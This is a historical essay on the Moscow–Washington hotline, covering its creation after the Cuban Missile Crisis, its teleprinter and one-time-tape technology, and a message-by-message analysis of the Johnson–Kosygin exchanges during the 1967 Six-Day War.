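# The Moscow–Washington hotline, 1963–1991: how it was used and what it achieved

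## Why the hotline was built and how it worked

The Moscow–Washington hotline is a direct written link between the leaders of the United States and Russia (the Soviet Union before 1991). It opened on 30 August 1963, ten months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Its official name is the Direct Communications Link, and the Americans who ran it called it Molink, short for "Moscow link". It carried no voice calls during the Cold War.

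The American and Soviet governments set up the hotline in the hope that fast contact would keep a crisis from escalating, that is, from becoming wider or more violent, or bringing the superpowers closer to fighting each other. Leaders could help prevent this through reassurance, by trying to convince the other side that an action, such as a fleet changing course, was not hostile. They could also use the line to send threats. Using it at all was a form of signalling, which means conveying intentions or resolve through words or acts, because it showed that a leader considered the situation an emergency. Whether the hotline prevented escalation, or mostly carried reassurance, pressure and signals of seriousness, depends on what particular messages did.

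### The delays of October 1962

In October 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade of Cuba to stop the Soviet Union from sending more nuclear missiles there. For thirteen days he and the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, bargained without a direct connection. On 26 October, in *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), Khrushchev outlined a settlement. Soviet ships would carry no more arms to Cuba and the United States would promise not to invade, so the Soviet military specialists on the island would have no reason to stay.

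A messenger delivered this letter to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m., or 9:43 a.m. in Washington. The State Department passed the text to the White House at 9:15 p.m. Washington time, eleven and a half hours later, a delay most accounts give as "nearly twelve hours." The embassy's telegram is marked 7 p.m. Moscow time. If that time is accurate, the embassy spent a little over two hours translating the letter. Encoding, sending and decoding its roughly 3,000 words and moving them through the department took the other nine.

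Before Kennedy had answered, a second, tougher message arrived, in which Khrushchev also wanted American missiles out of Turkey. Kennedy's advisers had to guess which of the two conflicting letters reflected the mood in Moscow. Kennedy (1962) responded to the first in *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter*. The reply went out at 8:05 p.m. on 27 October as a telegram to Moscow, a copy to the Soviet embassy in Washington and a press release.

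Moscow did much the same the next day. Gromyko (1962), in *Soviet Foreign Minister Gromyko's Instructions to the USSR Ambassador to the USA*, told Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin to let the president's brother Robert know that a favourable answer "will be given by radio". Radio Moscow then broadcast Khrushchev's agreement to dismantle the missiles. Kennedy (1962), in *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*, responded to the "broadcast message" before the official text had reached him. The White House gave his reply to the press at 4:35 p.m., and the telegram carrying it to Moscow is timed 5:03.

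During the Cuban missile crisis, the quickest way for Washington and Moscow to reach each other was by public broadcast. This worked on 28 October 1962 because the news was good and both Kennedy and Khrushchev were content for the world to hear it. It would have worked much less well for a confidential concession or an admission that one's own forces had made a mistake.

### Proposals, objections and the memorandum

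The idea was several years old by then. The economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling had proposed a rapid direct connection to Henry Owen, a planner in the State Department, who won over Gerard Smith, the head of its policy planning staff. Thacher (1990), in *Crisis Communications Between Superpowers*, a study for the US Army War College, places this around 1961, while *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012), a detailed technical history, dates Schelling's proposal to 1958. Jess Gorkin, editor of the magazine *Parade*, led the public campaign. On 20 March 1960 he printed an open letter to President Dwight Eisenhower and Khrushchev asking for a telephone line between them, open day and night, with interpreters standing by. Thousands of readers wrote in. Gorkin later lobbied Kennedy, Richard Nixon and Khrushchev in person, and all three publicly endorsed the idea.

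Some American officials opposed the link. Thacher recounts that State Department officials disliked the idea of a president dealing with the Soviet leader behind their backs, and that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned of Russian tricks. The Soviet government would discuss a link only as part of a general disarmament programme. Both sides had proposed better communications between heads of government in their 1962 disarmament drafts, the Americans in April and the Soviets in July, according to the State Department narrative reprinted in the Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. Those drafts were making no progress, which held up the link.

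The Cuban crisis changed how the link was proposed. On 12 December 1962 the United States gave the disarmament conference in Geneva a working paper with a set of measures against accidental war, and offered to agree on any of them separately. The Soviet Union accepted the communications link on 5 April 1963. Negotiators met nineteen times between 6 May and 20 June, when Charles Stelle and Semyon Tsarapkin signed the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963). It was the first bilateral arms control agreement between the two countries, and it required very little of them, since neither had to give up weapons or admit inspectors.

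The memorandum is short and sets up the link "for use in time of emergency". Each government is responsible for the equipment on its own territory, and must keep the link working continuously and ensure "prompt delivery to its head of government" of any message from the other head of government. A technical annex covers circuits, machines, codes and costs. The memorandum does not define an emergency, or require either government to send messages during one or to reply to them. The Americans had wanted loose terms, and in their working paper of December they argued against listing in advance all the occasions for using the link. They did want it kept, as a rule, for emergencies, so that other business would not make it less effective, and gave as an example a military crisis that seemed to threaten one of the two states directly and moved too fast for normal consultation.

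In its 1964 platform, the Republican Party objected that the Kennedy administration had driven allies away by setting up a hotline with "a sworn enemy" before any friendly government had one.

### What the link was for

The official purpose was to avoid inadvertent war, meaning a war that neither side planned and that arises from accident, misreading or loss of control. The title of the December working paper referred to reducing the risk of war through "accident, miscalculation, or failure of communication". The reasoning, as Miller summarises it in *Nuclear Hotlines*, was roughly that a nuclear war would be so destructive that hardly anyone would start one on purpose. In a crisis, though, one side can mistake an accident or an unauthorised act for a deliberate attack, or see provocation where the other meant none, and respond quickly and out of all proportion. If the other side can explain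 itself within minutes, the misreading may not last long enough to do harm. Kennedy made the same case in a speech at American University on 10 June 1963, ten days before the signing, when he spoke of "dangerous delays, misunderstandings, and misreadings of the other's actions".

Strategists had two further uses in mind if prevention failed, which were keeping a war limited and ending it. Two enemies can keep a war within limits only if both know what the limits are, and Schelling pointed out that bargaining over them gets much harder once the shooting has started. He thought tacit understandings might be enough, but that nobody should count on them. He also expected that the parties to a general war would have entered it reluctantly or by mistake and would badly want to stop it. The means of arranging an end to the war had to be provided beforehand, because leaders could not improvise them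 during the fighting.

These last two purposes appear in the strategists' writings but not in the memorandum. They also require much more robust hardware, because a link meant to end a nuclear war has to survive the start of one, and later analysts doubted that this one would. When President Ronald Reagan's administration restated the policy in National Security Decision Directive 186, *Installation and Operation of the Direct Communications Link* (1985), it again gave the first purpose, which was to reduce the risk of nuclear war and prevent delays and misunderstandings that might lead to hostilities.

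### One message, step by step

Suppose the president wants to write to Moscow. His advisers draft a text in English and he approves it. Under the 1985 directive nothing could leave any terminal without authorisation from the president or from someone he had specifically designated, and a two-man rule at every terminal guarded against an accidental release. (The directive replaced orders of 1963 and 1975, so details may have differed earlier.)

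The approved text then had to reach the Pentagon, because the main American terminal has always been in the National Military Command Center there, not in the White House. Even the secretary of defence, Robert McNamara, learned this only when the first Soviet message came in, in June 1967. He ordered technicians to patch the line through to the White House, which later got its own terminal. *Hot Line* (1985), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, describes the procedure in the mid-1980s. The text reached the Pentagon by secure telephone, by electronic transmission or by hand. The officer in charge had the door locked and telephoned the White House to check that the message was genuine, and then an operator typed it in.

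The hotline used teleprinters, in effect typewriters that send each keystroke down a wire and print what arrives from the other end. They worked at 66 words a minute. The Americans shipped four sets with the Latin alphabet to Moscow in July 1963, and four East German sets with Cyrillic letters arrived in Washington in August. Neither side charged for them.

Between each teleprinter and the line sat a cipher machine. It was a Norwegian model that anyone could buy for about $1,000, so neither government had to reveal its own secret methods to the other. The machine used a one-time tape, a long strip of random characters. Each teleprinter character is a row of five on-or-off pulses, which can be written as ones and zeros. The machine compared each pulse of the message with the matching pulse on the tape and sent 0 if they were the same and 1 if they differed. A letter with the pattern 10110,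 combined with the tape pattern 01101, was sent as 11011. At the other end, a machine with an identical tape applied the same rule to 11011 and 01101 to recover 10110. An eavesdropper without the tape could learn only the message's length, because for every text of that length, some tape would produce the same cipher. The cipher is secure only if the tape is truly random and never reused, so the operators destroyed each tape after use.

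The weak point of such a system is the delivery of the tapes, which the two governments entrusted to diplomats. Each government made the tapes for the messages it would send. American couriers took theirs to the American embassy in Moscow, which handed them to the Soviet terminal, and the Soviets delivered theirs through their embassy in Washington.

The enciphered message travelled by cable from Washington to London, Copenhagen, Stockholm, Helsinki and Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier served as the backup and let the technicians talk to each other. In 1965 a bulldozer driver cut the cable near Copenhagen, and the next month a manhole fire in Maryland knocked out a circuit. A Finnish farmer also ploughed through the line in his field, and Thacher relays a report that a thief stole twenty feet of it, apparently without knowing what it was. The radio took over in most of these incidents,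 according to a December 1983 article in the in-house magazine of the US National Security Agency.

In Moscow, civilian operators received the English text, and translators put it into Russian for the leadership. Leonid Brezhnev, who led the Soviet Union from 1964 to 1982, told American journalists that the Soviet terminal was in the Communist Party headquarters, across Red Square from the Kremlin, though popular accounts place it in the Kremlin itself.

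Messages from Moscow printed out at the Pentagon in Russian, already deciphered. Six teams of two worked there in eight-hour shifts, each under a commissioned officer who served as presidential translator. During a real exchange, the teams reported directly to the president. Under the 1985 directive, they sent the English translation to the White House by the fastest secure means available, and the Russian original as soon as possible, so that the president's own specialists could check the translation against it.

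Most of the messages the crews handled were tests. The Pentagon sent one every even hour and Moscow sent one every odd hour, all year round. The first American test, on opening day, was the typist's sentence about the quick brown fox and the lazy dog, and Moscow answered with a poetic description of the sun setting over the city. The two sides had agreed to keep politics out of the texts. The Americans sent the rules of golf and passages on chili, and the Soviets sent an encyclopaedic account of Russian hairstyles in the seventeenth century. These passages gave the translators practice as well as testing the circuits.

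### Thirty-eight minutes out of forty-three

The published files give times for some hotline messages. For one sent on 6 June 1967, the second day of the Arab–Israeli war, most of the delay came before transmission. President Lyndon Johnson spent three-quarters of an hour in the early evening with his advisers in the White House Situation Room, producing a note of about a hundred words. In *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*, Johnson (1967) told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the United Nations Security Council had just voted unanimously for a ceasefire and that he hoped the two of them could work together. Johnson approved the text at 7:45 p.m., the American terminal transmitted it at 8:23, and the Soviet terminal received it at 8:28.

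Thirty-eight of those forty-three minutes passed before transmission began. Typing the message at 66 words a minute would have taken less than two minutes. The file does not break down the rest of the time, but between approval and transmission people had to get the paper to the operators, check it and prepare it. The forty-three minutes exclude drafting, which came before, and translation into Russian and delivery to Kosygin, which came after.

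At the same speed, Khrushchev's 3,000-word letter of 1962 would have taken about three-quarters of an hour to send over the hotline, compared with nine hours by State Department telegram. But the hotline sped up only the transmission. People still needed as long to translate a difficult letter, argue about what it meant and agree on an answer, and after 1963 those were the slow parts.

### Why text, and why two languages

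The negotiators chose printed messages over the telephone that Gorkin had asked for and that films such as *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) show the president using. They did so partly because text is slower. The recipient can read a message twice and consult others before committing himself, whereas on a telephone he has to give some reply at once. A call between leaders who share no language also depends on tone of voice and on an interpreter working at speed, when one wrong word could matter a great deal. According to the Los Angeles Times, planners worried that a moment's impatience might come across as a threat, or that a man with heartburn might sound warlike. Text also leaves both governments with the same written record. Finally, strong encryption for speech scarcely existed in the 1960s, and the systems developed in the 1970s were secret national technology that neither side would have shared.

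To keep messages accurate, the memorandum had each side write in its own language, Moscow in Russian and Washington in English. The sender could then choose his own words without relying on a translator to convey his exact meaning. The receiving side did the translating. It could still make mistakes, but it had the authoritative original to check doubtful phrases against.

The hotline did not use a red telephone. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* calls the belief that there was one in the Oval Office misleading, but the belief persists. The Jimmy Carter Library in Atlanta displays a red telephone without a dial, with a placard linking it to the Moscow hotline. The Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline* points out that the placard is wrong. Some of the confusion may come from the 1971 *Annex to Agreement on Measures to Improve the U.S.A.-USSR Direct Communications Link*,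 which provides for "telephone band-width circuits". The term describes the capacity of the channel, which still carried teleprinter text.

### Upgrades and secrecy

That 1971 agreement, signed on 30 September together with a second agreement requiring each side to report certain nuclear accidents, added two satellite circuits, one through the international Intelsat system and one through Soviet Molniya satellites. The circuits entered service in January 1978. The cable remained as a backup, and the Tangier radio circuit closed. On 17 July 1984 the two governments agreed to add fax machines, which could send a page in seconds and transmit maps, charts and drawings, useful for showing the location of a stray aircraft or submarine. The fax link became operational in 1986, according to the State Department's *Agreement To Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984), and the teleprinters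 went out of use in 1988.

A secrecy rule in the 1985 directive affects how much outsiders can learn about what the hotline achieved. Copies of messages were kept only in the president's files, with other users he had designated, and at the terminals. Releasing the contents required the president's explicit approval, and only he could decide whether to tell the public that the link had been used. The Arms Control Association notes that no official list of uses has been published. Outsiders know of its use from messages that archives have since declassified, of which the June 1967 exchange is the fullest, and from what presidents and their advisers chose to disclose.

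## The complete message record: the Six-Day War of June 1967

On the morning of 5 June 1967 Israel attacked Egypt's airfields. Within six days it had defeated Egypt, Jordan and Syria and taken the Sinai Peninsula, the Gaza Strip, the West Bank and the Golan Heights. The Soviet Union had armed Egypt and Syria, while Israel relied on American support. Neither superpower was fighting, but neither could fully control the countries it supported, and Soviet ships were shadowing American aircraft carriers in the Mediterranean. Before the war the hotline had carried only tests and New Year greetings.

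The State Department has since published every message in *Foreign Relations of the United States* (FRUS), its series of declassified documents. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* reprints the texts with the surrounding telegrams and memoranda. The State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* gives the times that operators typed on the messages.

The thinking behind the messages is harder to recover. Nobody kept minutes of the meetings at which Johnson and his advisers wrote the American messages, so historians rely on what a few participants told White House staff late in 1968. McGeorge Bundy, whom Johnson called back to government to help run the crisis, remembered "drafts, redrafts, and more redrafts" but no real disputes. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, sat throughout the war, and *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline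 in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) infers from this that the committee agreed most of the Soviet messages, but has no Soviet drafts or minutes to confirm it.

### Nineteen messages and a telegram

The State Department's *Editorial Note* counts twenty messages between Johnson and Kosygin. Nine came from Kosygin and ten from Johnson. The other was a telegram from Secretary of State Dean Rusk to the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. Rusk had already sent it to Moscow, and the White House repeated it over the hotline while Johnson was on his way to the Situation Room.

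| Date | Sent (Washington time) | From | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June | 7:47 a.m. | Kosygin | Asks Johnson to press Israel to stop |
| 5 June | 8:15 a.m. | White House | Repeats Rusk's telegram to Gromyko |
| 5 June | 8:57 a.m. | Johnson | Promises to use American influence |
| 6 June | 5:34 a.m. | Kosygin | Asks for a ceasefire and withdrawal |
| 6 June | 10:21 a.m. | Johnson | Offers a UN text; protests at false charges |
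| 6 June | 6:07 p.m. | Kosygin | Accepts a ceasefire with withdrawal |
| 6 June | 8:23 p.m. | Johnson | Confirms a ceasefire alone |
| 7 June | 8:18 a.m. | Kosygin | Accuses Israel of ignoring the ceasefire |
| 7 June | 11:18 a.m. | Johnson | Agrees to a UN meeting; protests again |
| 8 June | 9:48 a.m. | Kosygin | Demands Israeli withdrawal |
| 8 June | 11:17 a.m. | Johnson | Explains a flight towards the USS *Liberty* |
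| 8 June | 12:01 p.m. | Johnson | Answers Kosygin on the ceasefire |
| 8 June | 12:20 p.m. | Kosygin | Has passed the *Liberty* news to Egypt |
| 8 June | 3:58 p.m. | Johnson | Thanks him and gives the casualties |
| 10 June | 8:48 a.m. | Kosygin | Threatens action, "including military" |
| 10 June | 9:39 a.m. | Johnson | Reports Israeli assurances |
| 10 June | 9:44 a.m. | Kosygin | Disputes them |
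| 10 June | 10:58 a.m. | Johnson | Repeats them and asks about Syria |
| 10 June | 11:31 a.m. | Kosygin | Has contacted Damascus |
| 10 June | 11:58 a.m. | Johnson | Notes that the fighting is ending |

Kosygin wrote first on each of the five days. Johnson began only one exchange, about the *Liberty*, and Kosygin had already written about something else that day. The public heard of fewer uses of the line. JTA's *'Reader's Digest' Reports Kosygin Hot Line Pressure on Lbj During Six-day War* (1968) repeats a magazine's claim that the leaders used it five times, which is probably a count of days.

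Simon and Simon use this record to test two interpretations of Soviet policy. Historians they call traditionalists hold that Moscow wanted peace throughout the crisis, while those they call revisionists hold that it set out to engineer a confrontation and give the Arab states limited military support. Simon and Simon reason that a government seeking peace would have kept the hotline for urgent and constructive messages, and that one seeking tension would have left it idle or used it superficially. They judge each Soviet message by its content, tone, cordiality and urgency, and place it somewhere between the two interpretations. They leave the American messages for separate study.

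### Three weeks of silence

The war followed three weeks of rising tension in which neither the American nor the Soviet leader used the hotline. According to Simon and Simon, on 12 May the Politburo gave Egypt a false report that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, moved his army into Sinai and expelled the United Nations peacekeepers there. He then closed the Straits of Tiran, Israel's southern outlet to the sea. Israel had said it would treat a closure as grounds for war.

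Before the war, Kosygin and Johnson wrote to each other by ordinary diplomatic letter. On 27 May Kosygin warned that Soviet restraint would not last if Arab interests suffered. The next day Johnson asked him for parallel action to calm the crisis, and Rusk made a similar appeal to Gromyko. Kosygin and Gromyko did not reply. The two governments then had no direct contact until the war began, apart from two meetings between their UN ambassadors.

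Simon and Simon count this silence as evidence for the revisionists. It is weak evidence, because Johnson could have used the line too and did not. On 5 June he told the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, that he had believed there was "at least a clean week for diplomacy". Both governments may have thought they had more time.

### 5 June: Kosygin opens the line

Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, telephoned Johnson at 7:57 a.m., while the Soviet text was still coming in at the Pentagon. "Allegedly Kosygin is at the other end," he said, adding that Kosygin wanted to know whether the president was in the room with the machine. Johnson said he could be there in ten minutes and asked what the Russians would want then, but McNamara did not know.

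McNamara later said he had the line patched through to the White House that morning. That is hard to reconcile with the recording of this call, in which he already tells Johnson about "a hook-up over in the Situation Room". Either the technicians had made the connection within minutes or McNamara later conflated several events.

Kosygin (1967) wrote in *Original hotline message, Kosygin to LBJ, 6/5/67, 7.47 AM* that the great powers had a duty to stop the fighting at once. He added that his government was working for this and that he hoped Johnson would use his influence on Israel. He proposed nothing specific, and Johnson could not check what the Soviet government was doing. Game theorists call this kind of message cheap talk because the sender gives up nothing by sending it, so a government playing for time could send it as easily as one that wanted peace.

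Rusk's telegram, repeated at 8:15, was meant to reassure Moscow that Washington had not been part of an Israeli plan. Rusk wrote that the Americans were "astonished and dismayed", that Israel had promised not to start a war while diplomacy continued, and that the UN Security Council should end the fighting. Kosygin could not check most of this either. Rusk left out what he had told Johnson when they settled the text by telephone at 5:09 a.m.: "My guess is the Israelis kicked this off." By the end of the day, analysts at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) thought so too, but Johnson never shared this view with Kosygin in any of his messages.

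Johnson sent his own reply at 8:57, working from a rough translation because the official one was not ready until 10:08. He agreed about the duty of great powers, promised to use "all our influence", and pointed to the upcoming Security Council meeting, but the Council adopted nothing that day.

The American operators had apparently asked their Moscow colleagues how to address the premier, and used the answer in a message to "Comrade Kosygin". Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador to Washington, was at the Moscow end. He later told Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, that he had been startled, and that the Russians wondered whether Johnson was making fun of them.

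Simon and Simon place Kosygin's opening message near the revisionist end of their scale, and suspect that someone in Moscow drafted it before the war started. They point out that nothing in it was urgent and that it could have gone through an embassy, where a few hours' delay would have done no harm. Before the war Kosygin had inspected the hotline equipment, asked how it worked and said it might soon be needed. Soviet intelligence had detailed reports of when the war would begin. Soviet officials often wrote statements in advance, and some of the news reports Soviet media broadcast on 5 June predated the fighting. Kosygin also mentioned only Israel and Egypt, although Jordan and Syria had joined the war hours earlier. Simon and Simon conclude that Moscow was playing for time and sent the message as a diversion.

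The evidence is circumstantial, and some of it is weaker than it looks. Rusk's telegram, which he had written that morning, also named only Israeli and Egyptian forces. Simon and Simon acknowledge that Moscow may not have known about Jordan and Syria.

Simon and Simon also argue that Kosygin cannot have been answering Rusk. By their account, the telegram reached the American embassy in Moscow at 1:25 p.m. and Kosygin left the Politburo for the hotline terminal at 2 p.m., too soon for the telegram to be delivered and a reply drafted. But they add eight hours to Washington time, and Moscow was only seven hours ahead that June. Rusk's telegram left Washington at 5:25 a.m., which was 12:25 p.m. in Moscow. If Kosygin did leave at 2 p.m., the gap was about an hour and a half, which is tight but possible. Their other argument, that Kosygin did not respond to anything Rusk had written, still holds.

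Even if Kosygin had a text ready, he need not have meant to deceive, since a government that expected a war might well prepare a message for its first day. On 9 June, CIA analysts took the kinder view that the Soviets had made contact quickly to proclaim an interest in peace and, by implication, to reassure Johnson that they planned no confrontation with the United States. On that reading, the Soviets conveyed most of their meaning by choosing the hotline, and the vague wording mattered less.

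### 6 June: a ceasefire with or without withdrawal

The next morning Kosygin was more definite. He asked Johnson to support both an immediate ceasefire and a withdrawal behind the armistice lines, the boundaries that had separated Israel from its neighbours since 1949. The withdrawal mattered because a ceasefire alone would leave Israel holding whatever it had captured.

In New York, the American ambassador to the UN, Arthur Goldberg, had already offered his Soviet counterpart, Nikolai Fedorenko, a draft resolution containing both. Under the draft, withdrawal would also not prejudice anyone's rights or claims, and governments should refrain from acts of force "regardless of their nature". Fedorenko took that phrase as an attempt to undo Egypt's blockade of the straits and would not accept it.

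Johnson answered Kosygin nearly five hours later, with the longest message of the war. He quoted the key paragraph of Goldberg's draft and asked for Soviet support. He also explained that the straits mattered to him because President Dwight Eisenhower had committed the United States to free passage through them in 1957, while getting Israeli troops out of Sinai.

The hotline worked poorly for this negotiation. Johnson's text reached Moscow at 10:43 a.m., but Goldberg had been talking to Fedorenko since ten and had already told him the substance. Moscow's communications with its mission in New York were also slow. Nathaniel Davis, a White House aide, noted at 1:15 p.m. that the Soviets were not adjusting fast enough to keep up with the Arab collapse, and that each hour of delay helped Israel. Soviet officials eventually grew so anxious that a deputy foreign minister telephoned New York on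 an open line to say that new instructions were coming. Fedorenko was to accept Goldberg's offer of a ceasefire with withdrawal or, failing that, a ceasefire alone, even over Arab objections.

Late in the afternoon Goldberg suggested a plain ceasefire "as a first step", and by about 5:15 Fedorenko, the Soviet ambassador, had agreed. Fifty minutes later Kosygin wrote to Johnson, accepting the American offer that Fedorenko had just given up. Kosygin said he had considered the American proposals and issued instructions, and he looked forward to a resolution that day on ending the fighting "with the withdrawal of troops behind the armistice line".

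Simon and Simon treat this message as redundant, since in their view Kosygin was only confirming the deal in New York. The wording fits Thompson's account better. Thompson was in the Situation Room that evening, and he recalled that Fedorenko had agreed to "a resolution Kosygin now wanted to get away from". The Americans were surprised and elated. They would probably have accepted a text with withdrawal in it, Thompson thought, but they all agreed to take advantage of what had happened. Johnson wrote back that the Council had just adopted the short resolution unanimously, without mentioning withdrawal. (This is the message that spent thirty-eight minutes between his approval and the teleprinter.)

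"The Russians suffered from a communications problem," Thompson concluded. He recalled seventeen months later that the Council might have tied the ceasefire to an Israeli withdrawal if Kosygin's acceptance had arrived two hours earlier. This is only one man's recollection, and Israel had made plain that it opposed such a text. Still, Kosygin's connection to Johnson was almost instant, while his connection to Fedorenko, who held the Soviet vote in the Council, was slow.

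The Soviet motive that evening seems to have been fairly peaceful. On 8 June Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, passed on intelligence suggesting that Kosygin had considered sending more aircraft to Egypt on the 6th. Rostow thought Kosygin was "obviously reluctant" to do so and was trying to use a ceasefire to avoid it.

### "You know where our carriers are"

In the same morning message, Johnson complained that Soviet press and radio had been accusing the United States of taking part in the aggression. Radio Cairo had gone further and announced that American carrier aircraft were attacking Egypt. Crowds had attacked American missions in several Arab cities. "Since you know where our carriers are," Johnson wrote, he hoped that Kosygin could correct Cairo's claim.

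This was probably the easiest to verify of everything Johnson told Kosygin during the war, because Kosygin could ask his own navy. Soviet ships had been following the carriers constantly since 2 June. On 5 June both carriers were more than 400 miles from Israel and Sinai, according to the commander of the Sixth Fleet, the American naval force in the Mediterranean.

Simon and Simon report that the Soviet government asked its ships in the Mediterranean whether American aircraft had taken part, and the ships replied that they had not. Soviet media then dropped the charge. American diplomats had made the same complaint through ordinary channels to little effect, so the hotline, or Johnson's name on the message, seems to have made a difference.

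Johnson's appeal to Kosygin had limited success. Kosygin never told him what Soviet ships had found, and the Soviet government did not publicly contradict Egypt's accusation that American planes had joined the Israeli attack. Egypt and several other Arab states broke off relations with Washington over the accusation. Johnson protested again on 7 June. On 10 June, after Nasser had repeated the story, Johnson asked Kosygin to state the facts in public, which would have embarrassed a defeated Soviet ally. Kosygin ignored the request in his reply.

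The messages of 7 June otherwise added little. Kosygin complained that Israel was ignoring the ceasefire and told Johnson that he was calling the Security Council back. Johnson agreed to the meeting and pointed out that Israel had accepted a ceasefire in principle while most of the Arab governments had not replied.

Kosygin's notice inadvertently caused friction in New York. Fedorenko's mission called for the meeting and submitted a resolution without consulting the Americans, which annoyed them. On 10 June Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat there, explained that Moscow's orders had been rigid and that Moscow had said Washington was already informed, as it had been over the hotline. An American colleague told Shevchenko that consulting the Soviet Union now seemed easier in Moscow and Washington than at the UN.

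### 8 June: the USS *Liberty*

The American ship USS *Liberty* was collecting signals intelligence off the Egyptian coast. On the evening of 7 June, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered it to move 100 miles out, but the order never reached it. Israeli jets strafed the ship at about 8 a.m. Washington time on 8 June, and torpedo boats then hit it, but it stayed afloat. Johnson reported ten dead to Kosygin that afternoon, and the toll later rose to thirty-four.

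The Sixth Fleet did not know who the attackers were. Its commander declared them hostile and ordered eight armed attack aircraft, with fighters, to defend the ship. This could have alarmed Moscow or Cairo, because American warplanes were heading for the Egyptian coast two days after Egypt had accused the United States of bombing it.

Documents in the Jewish Virtual Library give a fairly exact account of the warning. At 10:15 a.m. Foy Kohler, a senior State Department official, telephoned the Soviet chargé d'affaires in Washington to say that aircraft were on their way to investigate an attack and had no other purpose. Israel's admission and apology reached the Pentagon at 10:45, and Kohler called again at 11:00 with the news. Johnson's hotline message left at 11:17 and arrived at 11:24. He wrote only about the flight, stating that investigation was "the sole purpose" and that he hoped Kosygin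 would see that "proper parties are informed".

Kosygin replied at 12:20 that he had immediately passed the message to Nasser. He called the vessel a "Liberty Type Ship", apparently thinking the name referred to the class of wartime freighters, and Kohler telephoned the chargé to explain. Rostow told Johnson that exchanges like this were "one reason the link was created", since they kept each side from misreading what the other's forces were doing. Thompson thought the exchange was a very successful use of the line and had made a big impression on the Russians. Simon and Simon consider it the clearest case of cooperation in the war.

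Johnson's message did what the designers of the hotline had wanted, but its practical effect is uncertain because it came late. The fleet commander expected the aircraft to take off at 9:45 and reach the *Liberty* at about 11:15, but the message did not leave Washington until 11:17. The commander had already ordered the aircraft's recall at 10:40. Kohler's telephone call had also been an hour faster than the hotline message.

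Johnson was not entirely candid either. He called the *Liberty* an "auxiliary ship" and the flight an investigation, although the pilots had authority to destroy attacking forces if necessary. His central assurance was true, though, because the pilots had orders to protect the ship and not to pursue anyone towards land. Soviet ships near the carriers could also have seen the aircraft return.

Unlike the telephone call, the hotline carried Johnson's personal word to the man who would decide how to respond and gave Johnson a route to Nasser, who had expelled the American embassy two days earlier. Rusk saw that the morning could have been much worse, and told Goldberg it would be "extremely explosive" if Israeli torpedo boats hit a Soviet vessel.

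### 10 June: "including military"

Neither side used the hotline on 9 June, while Israeli troops pushed into Syria. Thompson thought Moscow cared more about Syria than about Egypt. That evening the Soviet Union and its allies declared that they would do "everything necessary" to help the Arabs if Israel did not stop and withdraw. Moscow broke off relations with Israel on the morning of 10 June. Simon and Simon estimate that Kosygin sent a message over the hotline about two hours later.

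Kosygin's message left Moscow at 8:48 a.m. Washington time, and Johnson had a translation at 9:05. Kosygin wrote that a "very crucial moment" had arrived. Unless the fighting stopped in the next few hours, the Soviet Union would take "an independent decision", which could cause a clash between the superpowers and lead to "a grave catastrophe". He proposed that Johnson demand that Israel stop fighting unconditionally. The Soviet Union, he wrote, would warn Israel that if it did not stop, Moscow would take the necessary actions, "including military". He closed by asking for Johnson's views.

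Thompson checked the Russian text to make sure it included the word "military," which he could do because each side wrote in its own language. The room was tense, and Richard Helms, the CIA director, remembered people speaking in the lowest voices he had ever heard at such a meeting. The advisers could not tell whether Kosygin was testing them or meant to send forces, and they worried that too polite an answer would look like retreat. Thompson wondered whether Moscow suspected the United States of wanting to bring down the Syrian government.

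JTA relays the magazine's claim that the Soviet Union had indicated it was ready to risk nuclear war. Kosygin did not write that, though a reader in 1967 could easily have taken his phrase "grave catastrophe" to mean it.

Johnson replied at 9:39 without making a threat in return. He told Kosygin that Rusk had sent Israel an urgent message the night before, that Israel had promised a ceasefire, and that the American ambassador in Tel Aviv had just reported that the Israelis believed the firing had stopped. He asked Kosygin to make similar appeals to Syria, which the United States had no means of reaching.

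Kosygin's answer left at 9:44, five minutes later. If the typed times are right, he must have been beside the operators, reading the message as it came in. The planners of 1963 had chosen text partly to slow leaders down, but two leaders waiting beside their machines could still answer almost at once. Kosygin wrote that he had "constant and uninterrupted communications with Damascus" and that Israel was advancing on the city with tanks, aircraft and artillery.

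The leaders now disagreed about whether the Israelis were still advancing, and Kosygin had better access to the facts. The Americans had no embassy left in Damascus, so Helms tried to find out what was happening through friendly governments that did. Most people in the Situation Room suspected that the Israelis were still advancing. Nicholas Katzenbach, the under secretary of state, had left to see the Israeli ambassador, Avraham Harman. He told Harman that Washington had passed Israel's assurance to the Russians and that it had better be correct, or American credibility would suffer. Harman replied that there was no move on Damascus and that Israel intended none.

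Johnson's advisers got their most useful news from watching the Security Council on television. They learned that Israel would accept any ceasefire arrangements proposed by the UN's representative on the ground, and Bundy included this in the next message, sent at 10:58. Johnson also passed on Israel's "categorical assurances" about Damascus and asked Kosygin to confirm that he had used his influence with the Syrians.

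At 11:31 Kosygin reported that he had just been in touch with Damascus. He now placed the fighting near Kuneitra, a town on the Golan Heights, and repeated neither the claim about an offensive towards Damascus nor the threat. If the fighting ended that day, he wrote, the next step would be Israeli withdrawal, and he and Johnson should stay in contact. Johnson replied at 11:58 that military action seemed to be ending. The two leaders had exchanged six messages in three hours and ten minutes.

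### What the fleet and the diplomats did

During the exchange, Johnson also signalled to Moscow by ordering the Sixth Fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean, a move he never mentioned in his messages. McNamara had asked whether the fleet, which had been circling, should turn that way. Helms pointed out that Soviet submarines watching the fleet would report the change at once. Johnson said, "Yes, go ahead and do it," and McNamara telephoned the order.

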